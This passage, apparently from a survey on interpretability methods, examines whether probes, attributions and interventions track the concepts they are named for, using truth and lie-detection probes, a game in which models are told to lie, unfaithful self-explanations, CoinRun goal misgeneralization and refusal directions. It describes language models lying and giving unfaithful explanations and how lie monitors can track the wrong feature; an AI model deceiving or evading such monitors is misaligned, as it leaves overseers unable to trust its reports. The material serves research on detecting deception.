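Grammar can create the same ambiguity. Probes that Levinstein and Herrmann trained on affirmative statements did worse than chance on negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain such failures by approximating a statement's activations as

activations = topic average + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction t_G points from false to true in both affirmative and negated statements, while the polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

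In a dataset of affirmative statements, p is always 1, so the last two terms become τ(t_G + t_P). More affirmative statements would give a better estimate of the sum but could not divide it into its parts. Suppose a probe measures activations along this sum. On negated statements, its average output for true ones exceeds that for false ones by

2(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = 2(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

The probe therefore classifies negated statements correctly if t_G is longer than t_P, can't separate true from false ones if the two are equally long, and reverses their labels if t_P is longer. The secret-bit game has the same structure if p stands for the user's role, because τp is then the prescribed answer.

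Bürger and colleagues separated the two directions by inserting "not" into statements from six topics and training on both the original and negated statements. On Llama 3 8B, the general direction had an AUROC of 0.98 across affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction had an AUROC close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones. The general direction also worked on German sentences and on statements joined by "and" or "or", neither of which was in the training data. A classifier built from these directions reached 94% accuracy on lies that a model told in more realistic scenarios.

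These results make it unlikely that the general direction detects negation, but they do not rule out the other alternatives that Levinstein and Herrmann raised, such as common belief. "The city of Bhopal is in India" is true and widely accepted, and inserting "not" makes it false and widely rejected. Separating truth from common belief would require true statements that most people reject.

### Correctness and the model's own judgement

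A model usually judges its own answers accurately, so a probe for correctness may detect the model's judgement instead. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, examined cases where a model endorses a wrong answer or rejects a correct one. Lu sampled eight answers to each of several thousand questions, some in mathematics and some asking for an actor's name. For questions that produced both correct and wrong answers, Lu chose one of each and asked the same model whether it believed each answer was correct. In one example, a model wrongly answered that 14 × 14 is 197 and then gave an 86% probability to "Yes".

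Lu computed a direction by subtracting the average activations for wrong answers from those for correct ones, without using the model's judgements. Lu then tested the direction from one subject on answers in the other that the model had misjudged. In all eight tests, covering four models, the direction tended to follow the model's judgement, ranking wrong answers the model endorsed above correct answers it rejected. AUROCs for this ordering ranged from 0.567 to 0.874.

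Unlike the ally trials, the data for these directions contained separating cases, between 249 and 2,146 for each model and subject. Including them was not enough for a method that averages over all the answers to separate correctness from judgement. For a direction computed only from answers on which correctness and judgement agree, Lu derives a difference of squares like the one for negation. The order of the conflict cases depends on which of these two concepts has the larger effect on the activations.

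Lu then used both sets of labels to compute a separate direction for each variable, giving equal weight to all four combinations. The judgement direction predicted judgements in the other subject with AUROCs from 0.572 to 0.928. The correctness direction scored only 0.167 to 0.441 for correctness. The labels are opposites on conflict cases, so by the identity from the secret-bit game, a score of 0.167 for correctness means 0.833 for judgement. The direction designed to isolate correctness therefore ranked the answers more by judgement than by correctness, possibly because the two directions partly overlap and judgement has the stronger effect.

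The pattern remained after Lu adjusted for the likelihood and length of the answers. When training and testing used the same subject, the one exception was mathematics, where the correctness direction for Llama-3.1-8B did predict correctness. The study covers models of up to 14 billion parameters and only directions computed from averages, so a more flexible probe might do better. Lu also kept only confident judgements on questions with mixed results, so the numbers do not measure how often ordinary correctness probes go wrong. "Self-judgement" may itself be too specific a name, since a model's "Yes" could reflect how familiar or fluent the answer seems.

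### Four concepts with adjustable overlap

*From Isolation to Entanglement* varied the degree of overlap between concepts. The researchers used a grammar to generate 382,459 sentences, each labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings", for instance, is active, present, positive and about science. They made pairs of values, such as "positive" and "science", more strongly correlated by repeating sentences that had both. They left the language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, unchanged. They trained probes and sparse autoencoders on the models' activations and tested them on sentences without the added correlation.

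If two features are each present in half of a dataset and have a correlation of ρ, then (1 − ρ)/2 of the items are separating cases. That is 25% of items at a correlation of 0.5, 5% at 0.9 and none at 1. Even at 0.9, a dataset of this size would contain about 19,000 separating cases.

The researchers scored each method by how strongly its best component for each concept correlated with the concept's labels. Labelled probes scored highest when the correlation between concepts was 0.9 or lower, although their scores and those of one kind of autoencoder fell once the correlation passed 0.5. Sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from the differences between texts, kept about the same average score even at 1.0. In a revised version of the paper, the researchers conclude that with a well-chosen method, correlated concepts are a minor concern unless the correlation is nearly complete.

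That conclusion is reasonable for partial overlap, where thousands of separating cases remain. The steady average at 1.0 does not show that the method can separate features that always coincide, because the researchers had not tied together most of the concept values in that average. They also acknowledge that no method can separate completely correlated concepts without further assumptions.

Most autoencoder features predicted only one of the four concepts, although each concept was usually spread over about ten features. By these measures the concepts looked well separated. To test whether they could also control the concepts separately, the researchers set the most influential feature for a concept to five times its highest value in the training data. They then used probes at the model's final layer to measure how much each concept had changed.

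Steering a feature strengthened its own concept but often changed others too. The researchers measured this with selectivity, the size of the effect on the target divided by the total effect on all values of the other concepts. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.62, depending on the model, the autoencoder and the correlation, and was mostly about 0.3. For example, if a feature for positive sentiment had a selectivity of 0.25, its effects on the eight values of voice, tense and domain would add up to four times its effect on sentiment, or an average of half that effect per value.

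Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 made little difference to this pattern, so the overlap in the training data was probably not its main cause. Interaction between features wasn't the cause either, because steering two features at once produced almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. Two features can therefore act independently while each changes several concepts. A name that fits what a feature detects may poorly describe the effect of steering with it.

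The probes used to measure the effects performed at chance on unrelated concepts in ordinary sentences, so they are an unlikely source of the spillover. But they measured activations rather than the text the model would have written, and the intervention was strong, at five times the usual maximum. The experiment also covers only four simple concepts in generated sentences.

### Planted distractors

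Removing the overlap altogether does not help a method that has no labels. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, studied contrast-consistent search, the label-free method that Levinstein and Herrmann tested. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's scores for two opposite answers to a question, training minimises

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

Let h be any yes-or-no property of the question, with a value of 1 or 0. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes the first term of the loss zero because the scores add up to 1, and the second term zero because one of the scores is 0. A probe can therefore reach the lowest possible loss by tracking any such property, including ones unrelated to truth. This is broader than Levinstein and Herrmann's argument about properties such as "true and commonly believed".

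The proof does not establish which property training will find, so Farquhar and colleagues added a known property to the data. They took film reviews, added the word "Banana" to the prompts for a random half and "Shed" to the rest, and applied several unsupervised methods to the activations of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The methods were good at telling positive reviews from negative ones without the added words, but their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50% when the words were present. Two methods that group similar activations detected the added word instead, as did many of the probes from contrast-consistent search.

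The words were random, so they did not match the sentiment in about half the cases. These cases separated the two concepts, but the methods had no labels to show which was correct, and they picked up the feature that was most prominent in the activations. Probes trained with sentiment labels still worked well, which shows that the sentiment remained decodable.

In a more realistic test, Farquhar and colleagues wrote a prompt that described a character called Alice as an expert on reviews and gave her a randomly chosen opinion. The methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The researchers had added this distractor themselves, but they point out that the probes may not represent opinions at all. The prompt contains "Alice thinks it is positive" or "negative", followed by a proposed answer with one of the same words, so a probe could succeed just by checking whether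 the two words match.

Another test removed this ambiguity by leaving Alice's opinion unstated. The task was to identify the topic of a text. According to the examples in the prompt, Alice always answers wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the probes from contrast-consistent search gave Alice's wrong answer on texts about companies, although they did well on other topics. The other methods mostly gave the correct topic. The effect was weaker in this test, but it is better evidence that a probe can track a character's view, because the text contained no opinion for the probe to match.

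### Finding and labelling the separating cases

Mixed training and negated statements worked because researchers suspected a particular rival concept and could label cases where it disagreed with the target. These methods don't test rivals that nobody has considered. Jayabahu's design separates the truth from the prescribed answer, and the changing code separates both from the letter. But a model that plays perfectly always gives the prescribed answer, so the main result can't show whether the ally-trained probe tracks the prescribed answer or the model's actual reply. Trials where the model makes a mistake would separate the two, but the study does not include that comparison.

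Cases that separate two labels can also take many trials to collect. Jayabahu estimates that getting at least n disagreements takes about n/(1 − p) trials, where p is the fraction of trials on which the labels agree. For 25 disagreements, that is about 100 trials if the labels agree 75% of the time, 500 at 95% and 2,500 at 99%. If the labels always agree, the researcher has to change the task or the model's behaviour.

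The cases then need labels. In the game, the experimenter sets the flag and knows when the model lies, but if nobody has caught a model lying, there may be no confirmed lies to train a monitor on. Farquhar and colleagues see a further difficulty with models that know things people don't, because people can only label statements as true or false based on what people know, which may differ from what the model knows. Unsupervised methods were meant to avoid this problem, but they expect that more consistency requirements would exclude crude distractors such as "Banana" and not the beliefs of simulated people, which can be just as consistent as the model's own knowledge.

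## Behavioural tests on inputs where the features come apart

Many concept attributions are claims that a model's output depends on one feature of its input and not another. Examples include the claims that a classifier judges sentiment and that a game-playing agent pursues a coin. To test such a claim, a researcher finds or writes inputs on which the candidate features predict different outputs, then records the model's output. The test needs no access to activations, so outsiders can run it on any model they can query.

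### Four cells for a sentiment classifier

Suppose a classifier learns to label film reviews from data in which every positive review mentions comedy and no negative review does. It labels held-out reviews from the same source perfectly. It may be following the reviewer's opinion, the mention of comedy, or a combination. Four yes-or-no rules use only these two features and fit the training data:

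| Rule for answering "positive" | Praised, comedy | Panned, no comedy | Praised, no comedy | Panned, comedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The opinion is favourable | Positive | Negative | Positive | Negative |
| The review mentions comedy | Positive | Negative | Negative | Positive |
| Either is true | Positive | Negative | Positive | Positive |
| Both are true | Positive | Negative | Negative | Negative |

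The rules agree on the first two kinds of review, which make up the training data, and differ on the last two. A researcher who tests only reviews of panned comedies and gets "negative" has ruled out the second and third rules, but the classifier might still need both a favourable opinion and a mention of comedy to answer "positive". Testing reviews of praised films in other genres as well shows which of the four rules it follows.

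Real classifiers rarely follow one rule exactly. Suppose this one answers "positive" for 100% of praised comedies, 70% of other praised films, 40% of panned comedies and 0% of other panned films. A favourable opinion raises the rate of positive answers by 60 percentage points among comedies and 70 among other films, or 65 on average. A mention of comedy raises it by 30 points among praised films and 40 among panned ones, or 35 on average. "Judges sentiment" describes this classifier better than "detects comedy", but reporting both averages describes it better than either label.

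### Word overlap instead of entailment

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) applied this design to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right by working out who paid whom, or just by noticing that every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. "The actor was paid by the judge" separates these two methods, because it has the same word overlap but does not entail "The actor paid the judge".

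The standard training set, MNLI, has 392,702 sentence pairs. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 that support the word-overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. A model that got all 261 wrong would lose less than 0.1 percentage points of training accuracy. About half of the 261 have a negation in the first sentence only, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model could classify them correctly by using a second shortcut.

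The researchers built a test set called HANS, with 30,000 pairs generated from templates. It covers the overlap rule and two narrower versions of it, and each rule gives the right answer for half of its pairs. For each rule, the table shows an example where it fails and the accuracy of BERT, one of the best language models at the time, after training on MNLI.

| Rule | Pair on which it wrongly predicts entailment | BERT where the rule is right | BERT where the rule is wrong |
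|---|---|---|---|
| All the words appear in the first sentence | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| The words appear there in an unbroken run | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| The words form a complete grammatical unit there | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

On ordinary MNLI test pairs, BERT scored 84%. If the HANS sentences were too hard for a model and it guessed, it would get about half of each group right, so scores near zero point to a systematic error. BERT got 0% when the second sentence swapped subject and object, but 39% on pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", so "follows word overlap" is a good but incomplete description of its behaviour.

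McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new pairs of the same types to the training data, and BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to nearly 100%. To check whether it had only memorised the templates, they repeated the training with some types left out. On one withheld type, where a phrase such as "behind the manager" makes the overlap rule give the wrong answer, accuracy still rose from 25% to 97%. But on another withheld type, passive sentences that do entail the second sentence, it fell from 100% to 0%. The added data still contained passives without entailment, and BERT had probably learned from them to answer "no" whenever the first sentence was passive.

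### Texture, shape and pieces of shape

Conflict tests became standard for image classifiers after Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They made 1,280 of these images in 16 categories and showed them to people and to four convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which process an image through filters that each cover a small area. The networks had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Researchers usually summarise the answers as

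shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People scored 95.9%. ResNet-50 scored 22.1%, and the other three scored between 17.2% and 42.9%.

The shape bias measure leaves out answers that match neither object. If a network gives 10 shape answers, 35 texture answers and 55 others, its shape bias is 22%, although only 35% of its answers matched the texture. Geirhos and colleagues note that many of the images were hard for both people and networks.

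They also trained ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which each photograph had the style of a randomly chosen painting, so texture no longer predicted the object. Its shape bias rose to 81%. The same architecture can therefore learn to rely on either shape or texture, depending on its training data.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises three objections to the original test. First, the transferred "texture" also carried colour and pieces of outline. Second, it covered the background as well as the object, so it took up more area than the shape. Third, people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape. The first objection is the most important for naming the feature. The images separated texture from overall shape, but if pieces of outline accompany the texture in every image, a network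 that follows those pieces gets the same score as one that follows the texture.

Burgert and colleagues instead removed one feature at a time. They cut each image into a grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt shape, smoothed the image to reduce texture, or removed the colour. A three-by-three grid mainly disrupts overall shape, while a six-by-six grid also breaks up local parts. The table shows accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original images.

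| | Coarse shuffle | Fine shuffle | Smoothed texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP, trained on images with text | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that ResNet-50 depends mostly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence. The comparison isn't quite even. By their own measures, smoothing at nearly the same setting left 52% of the texture, whereas the fine shuffle left only 18% of the shape, so some of the larger drop could reflect more thorough removal. But they report similar patterns in a second experiment with other operations, including a blur that removes more texture.

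Burgert and colleagues stress that the two tests also measure different things. A conflict test shows which feature determines the answer when two disagree, and a removal test shows how much performance drops without one. The film classifier that answers "positive" if a review is favourable or mentions comedy gives the same answer when the mention of comedy is deleted from a favourable review, because the opinion is enough. Likewise, a network could follow texture when it conflicts with shape and still recognise most objects without texture. The 2025 results undermine "biased towards texture" as a general description of these networks, but they don't show that texture has little influence when shape is also present.

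### Retrained copies that behave differently

Two models trained with the same code and data may get the same held-out score but rely on different features. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with similar held-out performance. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random parts of training. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs averaged 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated photographs, it averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, about 20 times as large.

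Their experiment with BERT is closer to a concept attribution. They pretrained the model five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to identify whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the usual test. The researchers then gave the models sentences that mentioned one person by profession and another person, with wording that made clear which of them the pronoun referred to. For each profession, they measured how much changing the pronoun's gender changed a model's choice. Across the models, the correlation between this shift and the share of women in the profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. A model's accuracy on the usual test was a poor predictor of how much it relied on the stereotype.

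This result means that a test showing one model relies on gender stereotypes does not show that another model from the same training procedure relies on them equally, so each retrained model needs its own test. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish such cases from those where the training data makes a shortcut necessary for the best score. In those cases, every model should have much the same defect. Large differences between models show that training did not determine which features they rely on. Agreement between models is harder to interpret, because they might all have learned the same shortcut out of several that fit the data.

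Retraining a model with different random seeds finds only the alternative solutions that training happens to reach. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) proposes training different models under set constraints and counting how many can be trained, to measure how far the task is from having a unique solution.

### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. On those levels, "get the coin" and "go right" describe the same successful behaviour. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still avoided obstacles and reached the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin.

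This rules out "get the coin" but doesn't establish "go right". In training, the coin always lay next to an end wall, so the agent might have been heading for the wall. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent reached it 114 times and went through every time, which favours "go right".

The agent's training also involved a second network, the critic, which estimates future reward. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and a coin's presence made no clear difference. "Go right" describes the agent's movements but not the critic's estimates, so an attribution based on behaviour may not apply to every component that training produced.

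To interpret a success rate, a researcher has to know how often an agent with the rival goal would succeed by accident. An agent that ignores the coin will often run into it on the way. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The follow-up suggests that the trained agent's small advantage could come from avoiding monsters and lava.

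Adding a few training cases that separated the features made a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agents pursued it much more reliably. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But there is no general threshold for how much variation is needed. In a maze game where the goal appeared within a region around one corner during training, agents kept heading for that corner unless the region was quite large.

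Langosco and colleagues ran another maze test, one with no correct answer. They rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Colour clearly guided it more than shape, but the reward fitted both "yellow things" and "lines" as the goal, so only the designers' intention could make one of them wrong.

### Features that training favours

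One could reply that only a few rivals may be realistic in practice, because networks learn some features more readily than others. Knowing which features a network learns most readily would then identify those rivals. Experiments with ambiguous training data can test this reply.

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) combined four linguistic features with five superficial ones to make 20 classification tasks. In one task, every positive training sentence had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", while the negative sentences had neither. Each test sentence had only one of the two features. The researchers scored each model on a scale from −1 (always followed the superficial feature) to 1 (always followed the linguistic one).

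The score is the correlation between the model's answers and the linguistic labels. If the two kinds of test sentence are equally common, and the model follows the linguistic feature on a fraction *a* of each kind, the score is 2*a* − 1, so *a* = 0.9 gives a score of 0.8. A score of 0 could come from guessing, from following each feature half the time, or from a rule such as "either feature" or "both features", which gives all the test sentences the same answer.

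Warstadt and colleagues pretrained versions of the language model RoBERTa on between one million and one billion words and tested them alongside the public version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. The models pretrained on less text could learn the linguistic features when a task required them, but mostly followed the superficial ones on ambiguous tasks. Only the public version favoured linguistic features with some regularity. To test how strong the preference for superficial features was, the researchers replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with cases that separated the two kinds of feature. Models with more pretraining generally needed fewer of these cases to switch to the linguistic features.

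A model can therefore represent a feature without using it. McCoy and colleagues make a similar point about BERT, which got every subject-object swap wrong even though other research suggested that it could tell subjects from objects.

In *What Shapes Feature Representations?* (2020), Katherine Hermann and Andrew Lampinen tested what makes a feature easy for a network to adopt. When two features predicted the label equally well, networks favoured the one that was easier to decode before training. In some cases, an easy feature suppressed a harder one that predicted the label better. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, how well it predicts the label, from its availability, how easily the network can extract and use it. Experiments that varied the two independently showed that availability can outweigh predictivity. A theoretical analysis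 found that a bias towards shortcuts is unavoidable in a simple nonlinear network but not in a linear one.

These findings support part of the reply. A researcher can expect a network to learn an easily extracted feature rather than a contrived one such as "deceptive up to 10,000 words". But easily extracted features are often superficial, so this bias may count against the researcher's preferred name for the feature. If "contains an instruction to deceive" is easier to extract than "is deceptive", the bias is a reason to doubt that a classifier trained on Luikham's instructed data detects deception.

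Using preferences to choose a name would also require them to be stable, and they change with several conditions:

- More pretraining moved RoBERTa from superficial features towards linguistic ones.
- Different training images moved ResNet-50 from texture towards shape. Burgert and colleagues also found that the same architecture depended more on colour when trained on medical images and more on texture when trained on aerial and satellite images.
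- A different random seed changed how far BERT relied on gender stereotypes.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability was higher when the shortcut correlated more strongly with the correct label, so the measure partly reflects the dataset. If a dataset contains several shortcuts, the measure can also miss one that the network learns later than another. Preferences are consistent in some settings, such as CoinRun, where agents trained with different seeds behaved alike. A known preference is a good reason to test one rival before another, but the particular model still needs to be tested.

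### Editing one concept at a time

Separating cases may be rare in ordinary data, and the ones that exist may be unusual in other ways. Researchers can instead make counterfactual pairs by changing one concept in ordinary texts. The concept's effect on the model is the average change in output:

effect = average of [ output for the edited text − output for the original ]

*CEBaB* (2022) collects such pairs to measure how concepts affect language models. Crowdworkers edited restaurant reviews to change the comments on one aspect, such as the food or the service. Klein used the same principle to rewrite reviews, which revealed "service" probes that responded to the food.

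Some edits change only a short phrase. D'Amour and colleagues compared a model's similarity scores for "a doctor is walking" paired with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking". A model that didn't associate doctors with either sex should give equal scores on average. Because the pairs are otherwise identical, a consistent difference has few explanations other than such an association.

*Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses the idea to check language models' explanations of their own answers. It estimates which concepts in a question most affect the answer and compares them with the concepts in the model's explanation. Suppose a model chooses between two job applicants and its explanation cites their experience. If swapping the applicants' names changes the choice but altering their experience doesn't, the explanation is plausible but wrong. The study tested three language models on two sets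 of questions and found that explanations could be unfaithful in this way. A model's explanation of its answer is therefore another attribution that needs testing.

An edit often changes more than the intended concept. Rewriting "the waiter was rude" as "the waiter was attentive and remembered our names" changes the opinion of the service, but it also adds length and detail. Suppose this edit raises a model's rating by 0.30, and a control edit that adds the same amount of neutral detail raises it by 0.10. If the two effects add up, the change of opinion accounts for the remaining 0.20. If they interact, for instance because detail matters only in favourable reviews, this subtraction gives the wrong answer. Image edits have the same problem. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that shape, texture and colour are too interdependent to isolate perfectly, and that shuffling an image adds block-like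 edges.

The edited text may also be unlike anything the model normally receives. One test of the word-overlap rule added "and true is true" to the second sentence of each pair, which reduces the overlap without changing the correct answer. If accuracy drops, the cause could be the lower overlap or the odd phrase. McCoy and colleagues instead wrote new pairs for HANS, using nouns and verbs that fit together plausibly. Online workers scored 76% on HANS, compared with 92% on ordinary pairs in an earlier study. But they were about equally accurate whether the right answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%). The difficulty of the sentences therefore doesn't explain why the models failed almost only on the non-entailment pairs, where the overlap rule gives the wrong answer.

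Some concepts can't be changed without changing something else. If a researcher changes a patient's sex from female to male in a question about pregnancy, the case becomes impossible unless the diagnosis changes too. Similarly, a researcher can turn an honest reply into a deceptive one by changing the reply, which usually changes whether it is true, or by keeping the reply and changing the facts or motives in the prompt. Either way, the two inputs differ in something besides deception. A researcher can use several kinds of pair, each with a different unintended change, and check whether the model responds the same way to all of them. If it does, no single unintended change is likely to explain the response, though the model could still be responding to a different one in each kind of pair.

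### Rivals that a test leaves open

Failing a behavioural test can refute a general claim outright. BERT's answers on HANS are incompatible with the claim that it reliably recognises entailment, whatever further data show. Passing a test supports a concept label only over the alternatives that the test distinguishes from it. Suppose the film classifier correctly classifies praised dramas and panned comedies. It isn't relying on the mention of comedy, but it might be counting enthusiastic adjectives. Sarcastic reviews such as "a brilliant way to waste two hours" would distinguish counting adjectives from judging sentiment, but a classifier that also passed this test might still fail on reviews that quote someone else's opinion.

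As in the counting argument, a finite test set can never rule out rules that differ only on untested inputs. In practice, the more serious risk is an ordinary rival rule that nobody thought of. The conflict images did not separate local shape from texture, and it was years before Burgert and colleagues tested the two separately. BERT passed all of HANS after retraining, and only experiments that withheld some sentence types from training showed that similar training could teach it a false rule about passives.

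The CoinRun agent's 114 passes through the wall also fit a rival explanation, that the agent was moving away from its starting point rather than going right. It always started at the left of the level, so the two coincided. A level that started the agent at the right-hand end would separate them.

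## Interventions on a model's internal activations

A behavioural test shows which feature a model's output follows, but not which activations produce that output. Interventions, which belong to the second level of Pearl's causal hierarchy, can identify those activations. It may still be unclear which concept those activations represent, because a researcher who only has cases where two features coincide will usually change both at once.

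### From ablation to steering

Suppose one layer of the film classifier produces only two numbers, (1, 2) for a panned drama and (6, 2) for a praised comedy. The researcher changes the run on the drama (the base) and can copy values into it from the run on the comedy (the source). A probe gives the direction d = (0.6, 0.8). The base's component along d is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, and the source's is 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 2 = 5.2.

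| Intervention | Change to the base run | New activations |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Remove the component along d | (−0.32, 0.24) |
| Activation patching | Copy all of the source's activations | (6, 2) |
| Interchange along d | Raise the component along d from 2.2 to 5.2 | (2.8, 4.4) |
| Steering | Add 5d, whatever the inputs | (4, 6) |

Ablation tests whether a model's output depends on a particular direction or unit in its activations. The researcher removes the direction, as in the table, or sets the unit to zero or to its average value. If the classifier then makes more mistakes, the cause may be the missing information or the unusual values that replaced it. If nothing changes, another part of the network may have compensated.

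Concept erasure is a more thorough ablation. A method published by Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues in 2020 trains a linear probe for the concept, removes the probe's direction from the activations, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than guessing. If the model then does worse at its task, its output depended on something in the removed directions. If "favourable opinion" and "mentions comedy" have identical labels, erasing the first also erases the second, by the label-substitution argument.

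Activation patching replaces activations in one run of the model with those from a run on another input, so the researcher doesn't have to invent values. If the model's answer moves towards its answer for the other input, the patched activations carry some difference between the two inputs that affects the output. Inputs about a praised comedy and a panned drama differ in many ways, and patching the whole layer transfers all of those differences.

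An interchange along a direction is more selective:

new activations = base + [d · (source − base)] d

Researchers often learn the direction with distributed alignment search (DAS). They propose an algorithm, such as "work out the reviewer's opinion, store it, and answer accordingly". They calculate what the algorithm would answer on the base if its stored value came from the source, then train d so that the model gives that answer after the interchange. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs on which the model's answer matches the algorithm's.

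Steering shows that a direction can control the output, but not that the model normally uses that direction. A direction that accurately detects a concept does not always control the output either. In the secret-bit game, steering with the direction that best detected the truth barely changed the answers. In the four-concept study, steering one concept usually changed others.

### Interchanges between cases where two features coincide

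In the film classifier's training data, praise and comedy always coincide. Suppose the classifier's answer depends on a single stored value V, which could record either the reviewer's opinion or whether the review mentions comedy. After an interchange of V, the answer should match the source review's opinion if V records opinion, and whether the source mentions comedy if V records that instead.

| Base | Source | Prediction if V is opinion | Prediction if V is comedy |
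|---|---|---|---|
| Panned drama | Praised comedy | Positive | Positive |
| Praised comedy | Panned drama | Negative | Negative |
| Panned comedy | Praised comedy | Positive | Positive |
| Panned drama | Panned comedy | Negative | Positive |

The training data can supply only pairs like the first two. If the classifier gives the predicted answer on 1,000 of them, both hypotheses have an interchange accuracy of 100%. Learning the direction with DAS doesn't distinguish the hypotheses either, because the two algorithms produce the same target answers, so the search returns the same direction for both.

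In the third row, the base is a separating case, but the predictions still agree because the interchange overwrites the base's value of V. The predictions differ only when the separating case is the source, as in the last row. If the classifier outputs "negative" there, V does not record the mention of comedy. As with the lie detector, this failure barely lowers the average, and the comedy hypothesis still scores 99.9% on the 1,001 pairs.

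### Two variables, one variable or a mixture

Even when two features always coincide in the data, a researcher can sometimes learn that a model distinguishes them. Suppose a review classifier computes its score as 2u + w, where u and w are units that are either both 1 or both 0 on every training review. The researcher can still switch them on one at a time and find that u raises the score by 2 and w by 1. The model therefore has two variables with different effects.

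This doesn't reveal whether u tracks opinion and w tracks comedy or the reverse, because the two units have identical activations on every training review. A negative review of a comedy would settle the question, because only one of the units would be active.

The model may instead have a single variable for both features, since nothing in training rewarded it for distinguishing them. In that case, researchers cannot change one feature without changing the other. They can still intervene on the variable to learn how it affects the answer, and run the model on new reviews to learn when the variable is active. If it is inactive on both panned comedies and praised dramas, it tracks the combination of praise and comedy, and neither of the original names is right.

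A third possibility is that the unit responds to both features, for example by adding 0.65 for a favourable opinion and 0.35 for a mention of comedy. Copying this unit from a panned comedy sets it to 0.35, about a third of the way from its value for a panned drama (0) to its value for a praised comedy (1). Neither single-feature hypothesis predicts this intermediate value. The model might still separate the features, because another direction in the same layer might track opinion alone.

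### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

Safety-trained language models usually refuse requests that they treat as harmful, so a component that is active on refused harmful requests could represent either harmfulness or refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025) found evidence that models represent the two separately. Activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the user's instruction clustered by whether the instruction was harmful, while activations at the tokens that follow the instruction in the standard chat format clustered by whether the model refused. The two groupings were not always strongly correlated.

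Steering gave further evidence. Steering along the harmfulness direction could also lead to refusals, as one would expect if a judgement of harm normally causes a refusal, so counting refusals can't distinguish the two directions. Zhao and colleagues designed a task in which steering along the two directions had opposite effects on the reply. For example, if answering "yes" to a question means that a request is harmful, a stronger judgement of harm should make "yes" more likely, while a stronger tendency to refuse should make "no" more likely.

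If both directions had controlled the same variable, increasing it along either direction should have had the same effect. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these models distinguish harmfulness from refusal. It is weaker evidence that "harmfulness" is exactly the right label, because a direction that tracked alarming topics might behave the same way. Researchers could test this with harmless questions about those topics.

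### Probes that are accurate but inert

Researchers often take a direction from a probe and assume that changing the activations along it will change the concept. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested this assumption on Meta's Llama-2-7B in *Pretty Linear Liars*. They gave the model 8,000 prompts, each a person's name followed by "was born in 19", and trained probes to predict the birth year from the activations at the end of the name. They then copied the component along a probe's direction from one person's activations to another's. If the assumption holds, giving someone born in the 1920s the value for someone born in the 1980s should move the model's predicted decade towards the 1980s.

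The table compares three directions: one from an ordinary probe, which minimises the squared prediction error; one from a ridge probe, which also penalises large weights; and one learned with DAS. For each, it gives the error in predicting the birth year linearly from that direction, and the squared error of the decade the model predicted after the interchange. Lower is better for both.

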